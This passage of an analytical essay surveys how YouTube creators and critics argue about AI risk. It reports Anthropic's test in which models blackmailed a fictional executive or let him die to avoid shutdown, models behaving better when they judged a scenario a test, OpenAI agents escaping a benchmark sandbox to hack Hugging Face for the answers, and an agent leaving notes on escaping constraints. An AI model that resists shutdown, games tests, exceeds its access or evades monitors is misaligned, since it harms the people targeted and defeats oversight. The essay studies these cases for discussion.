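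In a more extreme version, the models could let the executive die by canceling an emergency alert. Anthropic itself called this setup "extremely contrived".

Drew Spartz made a video about the experiment for Species, his YouTube channel on AI safety, and it flopped. He then replaced the word "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and by his account the video reached 10 million views, more than 30 times the channel's subscriber count. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he took the new word from a detail buried in Anthropic's paper. The title therefore had a basis in the research, but it highlighted the part the researchers considered least realistic, and both the murder and Kyle were fictional.

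### "Just fan fiction"

In an autumn 2025 episode of his video podcast, Cal Newport answered a listener who had read about the blackmail and asked how not to be scared. Newport explained that a language model guesses the next word of a text, and that Anthropic had given the model a long story about an engineer with a secret, which it continued in the way such stories usually go. He said about 95 percent of these scare stories are "just fan fiction", which Anthropic treats as the intentions of a being.

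Newport also said that the researchers had offered the model two options and that it sometimes picked the bad one. He seems to have misread the system card. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* quotes the relevant line, which says the researchers designed the scenario so that only blackmail could improve the model's odds of survival. That doesn't mean they gave the model a list of options. In an example from the June experiment, Claude listed its own options while reasoning, including doing nothing and accepting the shutdown, which it rejected because that would fail its mission.

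He is right that the scenario was contrived. Aengus Lynch, one of the June researchers, wrote that the team had gone through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail anyone, according to a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* The 96 percent is the rate in a scenario that the researchers had adjusted until Claude blackmailed someone, so it doesn't measure how often an office assistant will commit a crime. But Lynch was shocked that the same prompts worked on every other leading model. Because the team had tuned the prompts on Claude, their success on the other models suggests a shared weakness.

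A rare situation can still matter if companies use the models enough. Suppose AI agents carry out a billion tasks a year and one task in a million corners the model as Kyle's emails did. If the model resorts to blackmail in 80 percent of those cases, there will be 800 blackmail attempts a year. Nobody knows the real frequency, and the experiment wasn't designed to measure it.

Newport's claim that the model was continuing a story is harder to test, but the researchers collected some evidence against it. In another version of the experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in about 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it concluded that this was a test. If the model had only been finishing a thriller, it would probably have blackmailed him at least as often after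 recognizing the fiction. This isn't proof, because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behavior. The result is also a problem for anyone who relies on tests, since a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is.

The role-play explanation is also less reassuring than it seems. If a company connects a model to its email system, whatever the model writes will be sent, whether or not it is playing a role. The Next Web (2026) points out that Kyle would receive the same message and suffer the same harm whether it came from a wish to survive or from a statistical pattern that imitates one.

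AI Explained, the channel whose narrator doubted parts of *AI 2027*, covered the June experiment without debunking it. The notes for its video *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?* describe Anthropic's account as honest and report that models resorted to blackmail whatever their goal was, even when the prompt warned them against it. The notes also raise the question of whether the models "want" to do this. A viewer could conclude that they don't and still consider the behavior a reason not to give a model access to an email account.

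### Science fiction and headlines

Many skeptics add that the models learned this behavior from science fiction, where computers often resist being turned off. Anthropic studied the causes and, according to its alignment blog, tried training models on other kinds of writing, including fictional stories and documents about who Claude is. The company says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test, and it credits a new training dataset for the change.

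That success fits the science fiction theory but doesn't establish it, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause of a problem. The quick fix counts against the most alarming interpretation, that the experiment had uncovered a drive to survive that no amount of training could remove. But a score of zero on one well-known test is limited evidence about untested situations, especially if newer models recognize the story about Kyle.

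The last common objection is that Anthropic wanted headlines. Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, wrote on Bluesky that the company was getting the breathless coverage it had hoped for, which indulged "the fantasy of their being just a little dangerous". A member of Anthropic's alignment team has since partly admitted this, telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have results to describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

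So the researchers did want attention, and they presumably chose the scenario partly for its drama. They also published their code, which lets other people run the test without trusting Anthropic's motives. The comparison Anthropic published would also be an odd way to sell Claude, because Claude tied for the highest blackmail rate among the five that Fortune reported.

### The attack on Hugging Face

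Something similar happened in real life in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It was using a set of challenges called ExploitGym and had relaxed the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to steal the test answers. Reuters dated the start of the escape to July 9 and the attack to July 11, and OpenAI didn't notice for several days. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, calls it the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out an attack like this on their own.

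OpenAI said that one of the models was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated. The agents got into other organizations' computers, but they didn't copy themselves there. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the weights, the numbers that make up the models, stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout.

Newton posted about the incident on Bluesky and was taken aback by the hostility of the replies, several of which he quotes in his column. One user called the story "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Newton finds that ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked one of its partners, and law enforcement had become involved. He takes more seriously the idea that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that this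 would outweigh the damage. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.)

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, adds that Sam Altman said OpenAI had paused training after the attack. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he argues that a company wouldn't invent an incident that forced it to do that, and promises to admit he was wrong if it turns out that the computers needed rearranging anyway. *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"; Weiß, 2026) quotes an X post in which Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, mocks people who become "staggeringly credulous" whenever a story sounds cynical enough.

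The stunt theory has become harder to believe since then. According to *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a skeptical essay from Cybernetic Forests that grew out of a podcast appearance, OpenAI later published a full technical report, and METR, which tests AI systems, published an independent one. A hoax would have had to deceive METR and Hugging Face as well as the newspapers.

### Negligence, on YouTube and elsewhere

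YouTube's skeptics mostly avoided the theory that the incident was a marketing stunt. In "Scary Story or Marketing Stunt", a programmer who goes by Prime, presumably the YouTuber ThePrimeagen, says it was neither and blames negligence. According to *OpenAI model accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, a machine-written summary of the video, he thinks that OpenAI's marketing department may well have been thrilled afterwards, but that the incident was embarrassing for a company that calls its own models dangerous. OpenAI assumed that the test was sealed off and apparently left it unattended over a weekend.

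Prime also calls the models' behavior textbook "paper-clipping". The term comes from a thought experiment popular with safety researchers, in which an AI told to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into paper clips. He uses it to describe a model that pursues its goal by any means. That is very close to the third step of the argument for existential risk, so he accepts one of the main premises of the scary story he rejects.

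He concludes more broadly that the world needs open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the request because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. This is a drawback of strict safeguards. But Alexander objects to people who say GLM-5.2 defended Hugging Face. By his account, the attack had already succeeded completely, and the model only helped work out from the records what had happened. It didn't identify the culprit, and Hugging Face learned who was responsible when OpenAI confessed.

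Newport made at least two videos about the incident. In the first, he says it revealed neither new abilities nor an emerging malicious intent, according to Summify's *The Real Story Behind OpenAI's "Rogue" Model*. He explains that a language model only produces text. It needs a second program, called a harness, to carry out its plans, and in this test the harness did so without a person checking them. He compares the arrangement to "strapping a weed whacker to a dog", where the dog means no harm but you still want a fence. His episode notes link to both companies' own accounts of the incident.

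This is a good explanation, and it undermines what he said earlier about blackmail. In 2025 he reassured a listener that the model was only continuing a story. By 2026 he was warning that a harness can turn a model's unpredictable text into actions against a real company. If so, a model's tendency to write stories about blackmail is a safety problem for anybody who gives it a harness and an email account.

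In a follow-up, he says language models are good at producing plausible-looking plans but bad at respecting rules people take for granted, such as not breaking into other companies. Summify's *AI Isn’t “Out of Control” — The AI Companies Are* reports that he also discusses incidents in which hacking systems built by Anthropic and Meta got into other organizations' computers without permission. He wants people to stop talking about AI in general going rogue and to name the kind of system that keeps doing it.

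Newport contrasts these agents with capable systems that stay under control, such as Tesla's self-driving software, the protein program AlphaFold and Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy. These examples do show that a system can be very good at something without being hard to control. However, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of molecules and has no way of breaking into anything. The companies are trying to sell agents that can do almost any work on a computer, and an agent with that much freedom has many more ways to misbehave. Newport would reply that the companies could choose to build something else. His advice makes sense, but following it would mean giving up their main product.

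He also blames the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Mythos model had done well on hacking tests. The Financial Times reported that people at OpenAI had been warned that something like this could happen. On this account, the desire for publicity helped cause a real accident. Anyone who believes AI companies will do anything for attention therefore has reason to worry about their safety precautions.

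Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes the sharpest version of the negligence argument in an interview quoted on the website of the AI Now Institute, where she works. She says that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, but OpenAI "just didn't do the basics." She also says that talk of models with autonomy or intent suits OpenAI, because it excuses the company while making its products seem unstoppable.

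An expert on PBS made a similar point, calling OpenAI's monitoring very weak and below the standard for cybersecurity. The expert said that one of the systems had written in its log that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", and that OpenAI had nothing in place to catch that sentence.

Khlaaf is probably right that better engineering would have stopped this attack. But the precautions she recommends make sense only because a model may do things that nobody asked for, which engineers don't have to worry about with a spreadsheet. As models get better at hacking, the security around them has to get stronger too, and basic measures may not be enough next time.

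### Was it doing what it was told?

Another Bluesky user told Newton that a model's only intent comes from the prompt that starts it. Prime makes a similar point when he mocks OpenAI for being surprised that a model broke into things after OpenAI had asked it to. But the instructions were narrower than that. ExploitGym gives a model a particular software flaw to exploit, and Alexander notes that the model is explicitly told to use the intended method. In the post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum describes being especially struck that one of the agents had rationalized away an instruction not to cheat.

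David Spies, whom Alexander quotes, explains the attack by the benchmark's design rather than by malice or obedience. Many ExploitGym challenges have more than one solution, but a model gets credit only for the intended one and isn't told which one that is. A model that finds two solutions has to guess, unless it can see the answers. If companies also train their models on badly designed puzzles like these, they reward cheating. The attack would then be an example of the second step in the argument for existential risk, in which training produces goals that the makers didn't intend.

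A third Bluesky user said that the model "was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Newton accepts that training data influences behavior, but argues that people should worry more if science fiction about AI is self-fulfilling. Spies's explanation doesn't depend on these stories.

### What a real incident settles

Since July, skeptics can no longer say that models misbehave only in scenarios researchers have written, because nobody scripted the attack and the victim was real. But the models were taking a hacking test with their safeguards lowered, which is very different from an ordinary AI office assistant acting against the company that uses it. Nobody threatened to shut the models down either, so the incident provides little evidence about whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down.

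People worried about AI can also claim too much. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suspects that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any alignment training, in which case their behavior doesn't show that such training fails. Alexander thinks this is a useful reminder but calls it a guess, because OpenAI had then said only that it had removed the filters that block risky hacking.

Alexander also criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for being reassured by how little harm the attack did. He compares Cowen to a patient with early cancer who decides it can't be serious because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison assumes that the danger will grow, which is what the two men disagree about. Still, one mild accident is poor evidence about the worst harm more capable systems could do.

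The forum member who wrote about the instruction works for a safety organization and helped make a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. While working on it, they privately considered the idea of an AI escaping during a laboratory test "ridiculous". They now think that serious loss of control is the default outcome unless society responds. They admit that their beliefs depend heavily on gut feeling, and one vivid event is a weak basis for such a large change. But the event was a version of the scenario they had dismissed.

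The incident doesn't settle whether people should say that a model "wants" something. 80,000 Hours judged talk of a self-driving car's goal by whether it helps to predict behavior. By that test, "the models wanted the answers" does quite well, since it would lead you to expect them to look for another route when the first was blocked. "The models wanted to be free" does worse, because they left their weights where they were and went back to the exam. Newspapers that mentioned *The Terminator* encouraged the second description, and Newport is right to complain about it.

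He also made a video about the "worrying internal thoughts" in the agents' logs. According to Summify, he attributes them to the type of language model OpenAI used, not to conscious plotting. He may well be right about consciousness, but the logs are still useful. The text a model writes while reasoning affects what it does next, and a monitor could search that text for the word "unauthorized" whether or not the model is conscious.

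Reuters also reported that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's constraints. Newton treats this as a reason for urgent regulation. Reuters attributed the story to three unnamed people and couldn't establish a link to the Hugging Face attack. If the story is accurate, "wanted to be free" may describe some agents better than it describes the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

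Skeptics and safety researchers can agree about responsibility more easily than either side suggests. Newton argues that companies are responsible for what their models do even though they don't fully control them, and Khlaaf's argument doesn't contradict this. OpenAI promised in its policy to halt further development of any model with "critical" hacking abilities until it had adequate safeguards. When Newton asked whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached that level, the company didn't respond.

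## How AI safety creators answer the dismissals

Robert Miles, who mocked the theory that the Hugging Face attack was a publicity stunt, was answering skeptics on YouTube long before ChatGPT. He studied computer science at Nottingham, gave up a PhD to explain AI safety, and first found an audience on the channel Computerphile. Liron Shapira calls him the most popular AI safety teacher on YouTube in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, a 2025 interview on Shapira's show Doom Debates.

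### Miles and the ten reasons

In "10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety" (2020), Miles argues against ten reasons people give for not working on the problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had collected the reasons so that he could argue against them. The table lists them as they appear in *10 reasons to ignore AI safety*, a blog post about Russell's list, next to the kind of reply safety researchers usually give.

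| Reason | Usual reply |
|---|---|
| We will never make AGI | Betting against human ingenuity is a poor safety plan |
| It's too soon to worry | The time to start depends on how long a solution takes |
| It's like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | Nobody is spending billions to crowd Mars, but companies are spending them on AGI |
| AGI won't have bad goals unless humans put them in | Training can produce goals that nobody chose |
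| We should give AGI no explicit goals | A system that picks between actions is still steering towards something |
| Humans and AIs will work in teams | Teams need shared goals, and nobody knows how to guarantee those |
| We can't control AI research | Governments already restrict research on nuclear weapons and human embryos |
| You're against AI because you don't understand it | Some of the people who built the field are worried |
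| We'll just turn it off | A capable system would foresee that |
| Talking about the risks is bad for business | An accident would be worse for business |

The line about Mars comes from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell replies that when to start worrying depends on how long it takes to prepare, as well as on when the problem will arrive. Skeptics in 2020 mostly said that AGI was far away, so this was the right objection to answer, and the reply works whatever date you expect.

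Other items on the list are much easier to answer, because whether a critic understands AI or whether warnings hurt sales has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The business objection has also reversed since then. People used to tell safety researchers that talk of danger was bad for business, but by 2023 Conover was saying that companies encouraged such talk because it was good for business.

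One viewer whom Miles had persuaded to take AI safety more seriously thought he had missed an objection. In *Is working on AI safety as dangerous as ignoring it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the viewer worried that working on AI safety might in practice just mean working on AI, which would bring dangerous systems closer. This is a better objection than several of Russell's ten. OpenAI and Anthropic both began by promising to develop AI safely, and they now build some of the most powerful systems in the world. Miles and Shapira disagreed about a version of this objection in 2025. Miles thinks some safety-minded people should take jobs at AI companies to influence them from inside, while Shapira thinks this makes reckless companies look responsible.

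Miles told Shapira that the old video answers "a series of bad arguments", and that he wanted to make more videos about wrong claims he keeps seeing. The arguments viewers have heard are often bad, so somebody ought to answer them. But a viewer who has seen ten bad arguments refuted may think there are no good ones.

### The doom train

Shapira is a software entrepreneur who has been reading Yudkowsky since 2007 and puts the chance of doom by 2040 at about 50 percent. On Doom Debates, he invites people who disagree with him to ride the "doom train", whose stops are reasons to reject the argument for doom. Someone who finds none of those reasons convincing should have a high p(doom).

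The main version has eleven stops: AGI isn't coming soon; AI can't go far beyond human intelligence; it won't be a physical threat; intelligence makes a mind morally good; companies will develop AI safely; its abilities will grow at a manageable pace; it won't try to conquer the universe; people can solve alignment; solving it will bring peace; an unaligned superintelligence would spare us; and predicting doom is bad reasoning. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, Shapira puts the economist Robin Hanson at the first stop because Hanson thinks the current boom may end in a slump like earlier ones. LeCun gets off much later because he expects engineers to solve alignment.

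It is useful to ask skeptics which claim in the argument for AI risk they think is false. Their answers separate those who think AI is feeble from those who think it will be powerful but obedient, a difference that short clips usually don't show. The marketing argument doesn't correspond to any of these claims, since it is about companies.

The train works less well for someone with moderate doubts about every stop. A passenger who thinks each of the eleven reasons has a 15 percent chance of being right would never get off, but multiplying the chances that each is wrong gives only a 17 percent chance that all of them are. Shapira warns against taking such calculations literally, because the stops aren't independent. He has also made an episode with 83 stops, according to the Doom Debates podcast listing. With that many, even a 1 percent doubt at each would bring the total down to 43 percent,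 so the result depends partly on how many stops the argument is divided into.

### Would a smarter machine be a kinder one?

In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, went through the full list of objections with Shapira. Their largest early disagreement was over whether intelligence brings moral goodness. Robins gave that a 30 percent chance and Shapira 2 percent.

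Robins was allowing for the possibility of moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks. He pointed out that simple animals seem to have no morality, that people in early societies mostly cared about their own family or tribe, and that people later developed principles meant to apply to everyone. More intelligence might continue this trend, and a mind that really understood what suffering feels like might see that it should prevent it.

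Shapira asked how anyone could physically discover moral truth, since a brain is made of atoms and moral truth would have to affect those atoms. He thinks people are moral because creatures who trade and cooperate do better than those who don't. An AI trained by rewards would learn whatever earned the rewards.

Shapira also brought up psychopaths, some of whom are cleverer than almost everyone else and stay psychopaths all their lives. Robins replied that probably more than 95 percent of the smartest people are decent. Shapira answered with game theory, saying that a few cheats can do very well in a society where most people trust each other, but if there are too many, everyone becomes suspicious and cheating stops working. So psychopaths stay rare for reasons that have nothing to do with moral insight, and those reasons wouldn't restrain an AI that didn't need anyone's cooperation.

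By then they agreed that an extremely intelligent psychopath is possible, and were arguing only about how likely people are to build one. Robins said he could come down to 20 or even 15 percent, but first wanted to hear from a committed defender of the other side.

That defender could have made a stronger argument against Shapira. Numbers don't push atoms around either, yet people have discovered a lot about them. Shapira himself, in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, admires Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes as an example of what people can know. A moral realist will say that if reasoning can reach mathematical truths, it can reach moral ones too. Shapira would do better to grant this and rely on the point about con artists, that knowing what is right doesn't make anyone do it.

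Another, less philosophical reason for hope is that language models learn from the writing of mostly decent people and companies then train them to behave well, so they might turn out roughly aligned without special effort. Robins had given this "alignment by default" a 40 percent chance, but lowered it to 15 percent after reading an Anthropic paper about misbehaving models three weeks earlier. The paper changed his mind more than Shapira's argument about morality did.

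### Nine challengers in Berkeley

On June 6, 2026, Shapira debated audience members at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley with close ties to LessWrong. He borrowed the format of Surrounded, a YouTube series in which one person argues with a circle of opponents. Nine people challenged him on three claims. Each turn lasted two to five minutes and usually ended when enough of the audience had raised flags to call for somebody else. Shapira (2026) published the transcript.

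Shapira's first claim was that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon. Igor M. objected that companies use exponentially more electricity to train each generation of AI, and that a godlike one might need more than the Earth can supply. Shapira replied that a human brain runs on 20 watts, so intelligence doesn't have to use that much energy. Igor agreed that efficiency could improve but didn't expect this before 2032, and Shapira said that 2032 was soon enough for him. Two challengers later, he said "soon" meant within ten years, then added that 2050 would still be pretty soon. Moving the date later makes the claim harder to refute. Shapira never answered Igor's other suggestion, that humans may already be close to the limit of useful intelligence, like a ball that can't be polished much smoother.

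The second claim was that nobody will align the first superintelligences. Shapira compared today's safety tests to an exam that a student passes by spotting the answers in a mirror. A challenger called Ishan said this assumed that AI starts out wanting to kill people and then hides it. He argued that an untrained model has no inclinations, and that if Claude lies about having written good code, its makers have accidentally rewarded lying.

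This was probably the best objection of the day, and Shapira changed the subject. He asked Ishan to imagine predicting, five billion years ago, that life would appear and spread, and said the universe is heading toward self-copying superintelligent programs in a similar way. Ishan answered that such a grand prediction needs evidence. Shapira could have made a stronger reply using Ishan's own example. If companies can accidentally train a model to lie about code, they can accidentally train a more capable one to pursue other goals they didn't intend, and this argument doesn't assume that the model started out hostile.

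Slava, who came next, argued that future AI will be made up of teams of agents that send each other readable messages, like departments in a company, and that weaker agents could monitor them. Shapira conceded that such a system would be easier to inspect, but worried that one agent would start copying itself "for whatever reason" and then avoid being readable, as computer viruses have spread further than their creators wanted. In the Hugging Face attack a month later, the agents' logs were readable, as Slava expected, but OpenAI had no monitor that caught the warning in them.

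Peter Clark raised the objection about morality again, with a better example than Robins had used. He argued that a superintelligence might protect the species that created it, just as loggers leave valuable forests alone to protect the spotted owl. Shapira granted that some AI might set aside a habitat for people, but expected it to lose to rivals that used every resource for themselves.

That reply depends on there being rivals, and whether there would be any became the main dispute over Shapira's third claim, that even aligned superintelligence would be lethal. Shapira imagined many groups, each with an AI that obeys it, in something like an arms race between 50 nuclear powers. One challenger thought this would bring terrorist attacks and mass death, but not extinction, because large and fairly stable institutions would control most of the computing power. William said that the leading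 company would be a month or more ahead, which is plenty of time for a godlike AI to stop the others, and that an aligned one would keep the peace. Shapira agreed that this could happen and said he expected a fast takeoff.

Marius then told Shapira that he couldn't just assume there would be many competing AIs, because somebody arguing for doom has to justify every step. When Marius asked whether the leader's advantage would grow, Shapira answered, "I haven't thought about it. I could go either way." That left the third claim with little support.

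Losing the third claim weakens Shapira's argument less than Marius suggested, because it describes a second route to the same disaster rather than a step the first route depends on. It is meant for listeners who think he is wrong about alignment. Suppose unaligned superintelligence always kills everyone, and rivalry between aligned superintelligences does so a quarter of the time. A pessimist who gives alignment a 40 percent chance gets 60 percent doom from the first route and another 10 from the second. An optimist who gives alignment a 90 percent chance gets 10 percent from the first and 22.5 from the second. The third claim therefore matters most for the optimists Shapira was trying to persuade, and his audience had found a weak point in it.

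None of the challengers said that language models are glorified autocorrect, that the companies had invented the danger, or that the subject was a distraction. Their objections were harder to answer than those of most YouTube skeptics, but Shapira would need different answers for Conover's viewers.

### Do the guests change their minds?

Shapira told the hosts of another podcast, "I never changed the guest's mind", but then allowed one exception, Robins, who went from 3 percent to 8 percent.

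The stops on the train contributed little to Robins's conversion, because his answers there had already taken him to 38 percent. He had then lowered that to 3 percent because earlier predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters thought people would be fine, and AI insiders and government officials didn't seem worried. Together, these reasons divided his odds by about 20. Shapira questioned how much outsiders can learn from insiders' calm, and Robins gave such evidence less weight. Anyone repeating his calculation in late 2026 would also have to account for the frightened employees at Anthropic and OpenAI.

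The economist Noah Smith also raised his estimate and returned to discuss it with Shapira. He had been writing about AI and human disempowerment on his blog, so the show may not be the reason. During the visit, he said that Shapira and Yudkowsky had achieved nothing in policy because they talk to politicians as if they were on LessWrong. Mike Israetel, a sports scientist, also returned for a second debate with Shapira but still did not accept his full argument for AI doom.

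Shapira used to think unemployment from AI wasn't a serious problem. One of his guests, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, persuaded him to worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their economic bargaining power as machines do more of their work, without a sudden takeover.

Eneasz Brodski, one of the podcast's hosts, wasn't surprised by the guests' stubbornness. He had once been religious, and it took months of arguments, rather than a single conversation, for him to stop believing. If other people are like him, a guest's number at the end of an episode is a poor measure of whether the debate worked. Viewers may also be more open to persuasion than somebody defending a position in public.

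Shapira compares himself to a "camper" in a shooting game, a player who stays in one spot and picks off whoever comes past. That is a little unfair to him, since he practised for his debate with Hanson by arguing Hanson's side against another guest. But someone who has answered the same objection 50 times can easily mistake a new one for it, as happened with Ishan. Brodski suggested dropping the full tour and starting with each guest's one or two biggest objections, and Shapira thought that was a good point. It would leave more time for the arguments that are hardest to answer.

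### AI in Context goes through the book

AI in Context had more time to prepare its answers. Its first two videos were stories, one about *AI 2027* and the other about xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler. By early 2026 they had passed 10 million and 3 million views, respectively. For the third, the channel wanted to present a complete argument and chose the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

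The video treats the book's argument better than most of the dismissals do. 80,000 Hours, which runs the channel, says that Aric Floyd interviewed Nate Soares for five hours to understand his whole worldview. The team also interviewed Carlsmith, who estimates the danger to be far lower than Soares does, along with the congressman Bill Foster, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. They have a range of views on the book, and the video also covers where its makers disagree with the book.

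The video still tells a story, adapted from the fictional scenario in the book, about an AI called Sable. One admirer on the Effective Altruism Forum didn't understand how releasing a virus stopped Sable's competitors, why the virus stopped when it did, or why Sable later did what led to extinction. Another thought the video might be too technical for a general audience. Skeptics such as Marcus also ask how an AI would cause extinction. If a sympathetic viewer has the same question, this is probably still the hardest part to explain, though a story can give only one example of how it might happen.

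### A debunker gives the warning a hearing

Dave Farina argues against flat-Earthers, vaccine opponents and climate change deniers on his YouTube channel, Professor Dave Explains. In his summer 2025 video *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Humanity?*, he treated AI as a possible threat to human survival and directed viewers to ControlAI. Some viewers objected, so in 2026 he put their objections to ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI*.

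Farina begins by saying he can't debunk claims about AI risk as he would the false claim that the Earth is flat, because both doom and reassurance are predictions about uncertain events, and nobody fully understands how the models work. He says he knows little about technology and has no precise position, though he finds the blackmail experiments very convincing and the charge of hype somewhat convincing.

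Miotti has a good answer to the objection that AI is only fancy autocomplete. He grants that the objection had some force against early language models, but points out that companies now train AI to pursue long tasks and use computers without supervision. When Farina suggests that a machine trying to preserve itself must be sentient, Miotti doesn't use this to support his case. He says the danger comes from what a system can do, whether or not it has experiences.

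He has more trouble with the complaint that models misbehave only in contrived tests. He replies that assuming they won't misbehave elsewhere is a gamble, and tells a story about Anthropic's Mythos getting out of a sealed test environment and emailing an engineer. He doesn't say what the testers had asked Mythos to do, which a skeptic would want to know first.

To answer the marketing argument, Miotti asks what people would think if Apple started building nuclear weapons. Nobody would dismiss it as hype for the next iPhone. But everyone knows that nuclear weapons work, and the skeptics doubt that the AI companies have anything that dangerous. If Apple merely announced that its next phone might destroy the world, most people would suspect it was marketing. Miotti's better reply is that taking the risk seriously would mean stopping the companies from building superintelligence, which would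 destroy much of their value. He also says some chief executives have talked less about extinction as they have got closer to building it.

Miotti also sorts his critics into three groups: those who think AI will never reach superintelligence, those who think preventing it is the wrong policy for now, and those who expect superintelligence and think it would be safe. He says he almost never meets anyone in the third group, so he spends little time on them. But LeCun argued for that position at the Munk Debate, and Ishan, William and Peter Clark each defended a version of it in Berkeley. They accept more of Miotti's argument than his other critics do, so their objections are the most important for him to answer.

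Farina concludes that the extinction risk is credible but not certain. He says even a single-digit probability would deserve serious attention, and that the actual probability seems higher. He presents the objections fairly, but he reads them out himself after saying he is convinced. A critic in the studio could have asked about the Apple comparison.

### Critics still waiting for a reply

No safety creator seems to have answered Conover, Collier or Brown by name. There is little need to answer Collier, since her video is about other harms. Miotti gives a general reply to Conover's main argument. The lack of a reply to Brown is more noticeable because he has attacked several channels by name for their AI videos.

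The closest thing to a reply is probably Doom Debates' *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, from January 2025, in which Shapira responds to a conference talk by Bryan Cantrill. Cantrill had argued, much as Brown did, that people who have built difficult systems know intelligence isn't enough. Shapira spends about an hour on the talk, covering Cantrill's example of a hard engineering problem at Oxide and his points about teamwork and other human qualities. Cantrill is a strong opponent because his argument still applies if AI becomes very clever.

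*Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments* (Shapira, 2025) uses the James Webb Space Telescope to show that people can reason about things they can't fully test in advance. The telescope had to travel to a distant orbit and unfold perfectly the first time, and it did. So a long, complicated plan can work on the first attempt if the planners are good enough, which counts against Cantrill's argument. The telescope's success also gives some hope to people who think engineers could align a superintelligence on the first try. But unlike AI developers, the telescope's engineers understood their machine, and they spent years testing its parts. They also had nobody trying to stop them, whereas an AI planning a takeover would face opposition.

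## Audience size and the claim that doom distracts from present harms

People who know the *AI 2027* story from YouTube are far more likely to have heard Aric Floyd tell it than to have heard Carl Brown object to it. Brown was responding to the written scenario, not Floyd's video. The counts in the table come from Internet of Bugs, 80,000 Hours and The Philadelphia Inquirer. Floyd's video later passed 10 million views, according to 80,000 Hours.

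| Video | Position | Views | Channel's subscribers | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, "No, AI Will Not Doom Us All" | Skeptical | 36,000 | 86,300 | November 2025 |
| AI in Context on *AI 2027* | Warning | 8.9 million | About 197,000 gained from this video | December 2025 |
| AI in Context on MechaHitler | Warning | 2.7 million | About 50,000 gained from this video | December 2025 |
| SciShow, "We've Lost Control of AI" | Warning, sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million | More than 8 million | April 2026 |
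| Another YouTube video paid for by ControlAI | Warning | 1.6 million | | April 2026 |
| Species on the blackmail experiment | Warning | 10 million | More than 300,000 | April 2026 |

Floyd's video had been out for five months and Brown's for three weeks, which exaggerates the gap in views, but Brown's would still have been far behind with ten times as many.

The table doesn't show that warnings generally draw more viewers than rebuttals. Brown has a small audience for a skeptic, and Sabine Hossenfelder has about 20 times as many followers. The warnings listed are also the successful ones, which their makers like to talk about, whereas the videos on ControlAI's own channel got hardly any views. Before Floyd's video came out, 80,000 Hours expected it to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. Brown's view count was within that range, so his result looks fairly ordinary and Floyd's exceptional.

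### What a view measures

A view means somebody started watching. People spent 1.4 million hours on Floyd's video, or about nine and a half minutes per view. The view count doesn't measure how many people agreed with him, or how many different people watched, since some came back.

Likes and comments don't help much. About 8 percent of views led to a like for Brown, compared with 4 percent for Floyd, but the difference probably reflects who was watching. Most of Brown's viewers may have been regulars who already shared his doubts, while YouTube was showing Floyd's video to millions of strangers. Floyd's video also had only about one comment for every 250 views, so its commenters could easily be unrepresentative of its viewers.

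A famous creator's recommendation may also matter less than people expect. Hank Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. Staff at 80,000 Hours couldn't find a clear effect on the video's views, though they suspect his recommendation brought in subscribers.

View counts don't measure persuasion. If Brown changed the minds of one viewer in 20 and Floyd one in 10,000, Brown would have persuaded 1,800 people and Floyd 1,000, despite Floyd's much larger audience. To measure persuasion, a researcher would have to randomly choose which participants see a video, then compare the opinions of those who saw it with those who didn't.

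80,000 Hours admits that it has no good data on who watches the videos or whether they change anyone's behavior. Its staff guess that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour of reading the charity's website. When someone who evaluates animal charities asked what the videos were supposed to achieve, 80,000 Hours replied that the team hadn't settled on a measure yet.

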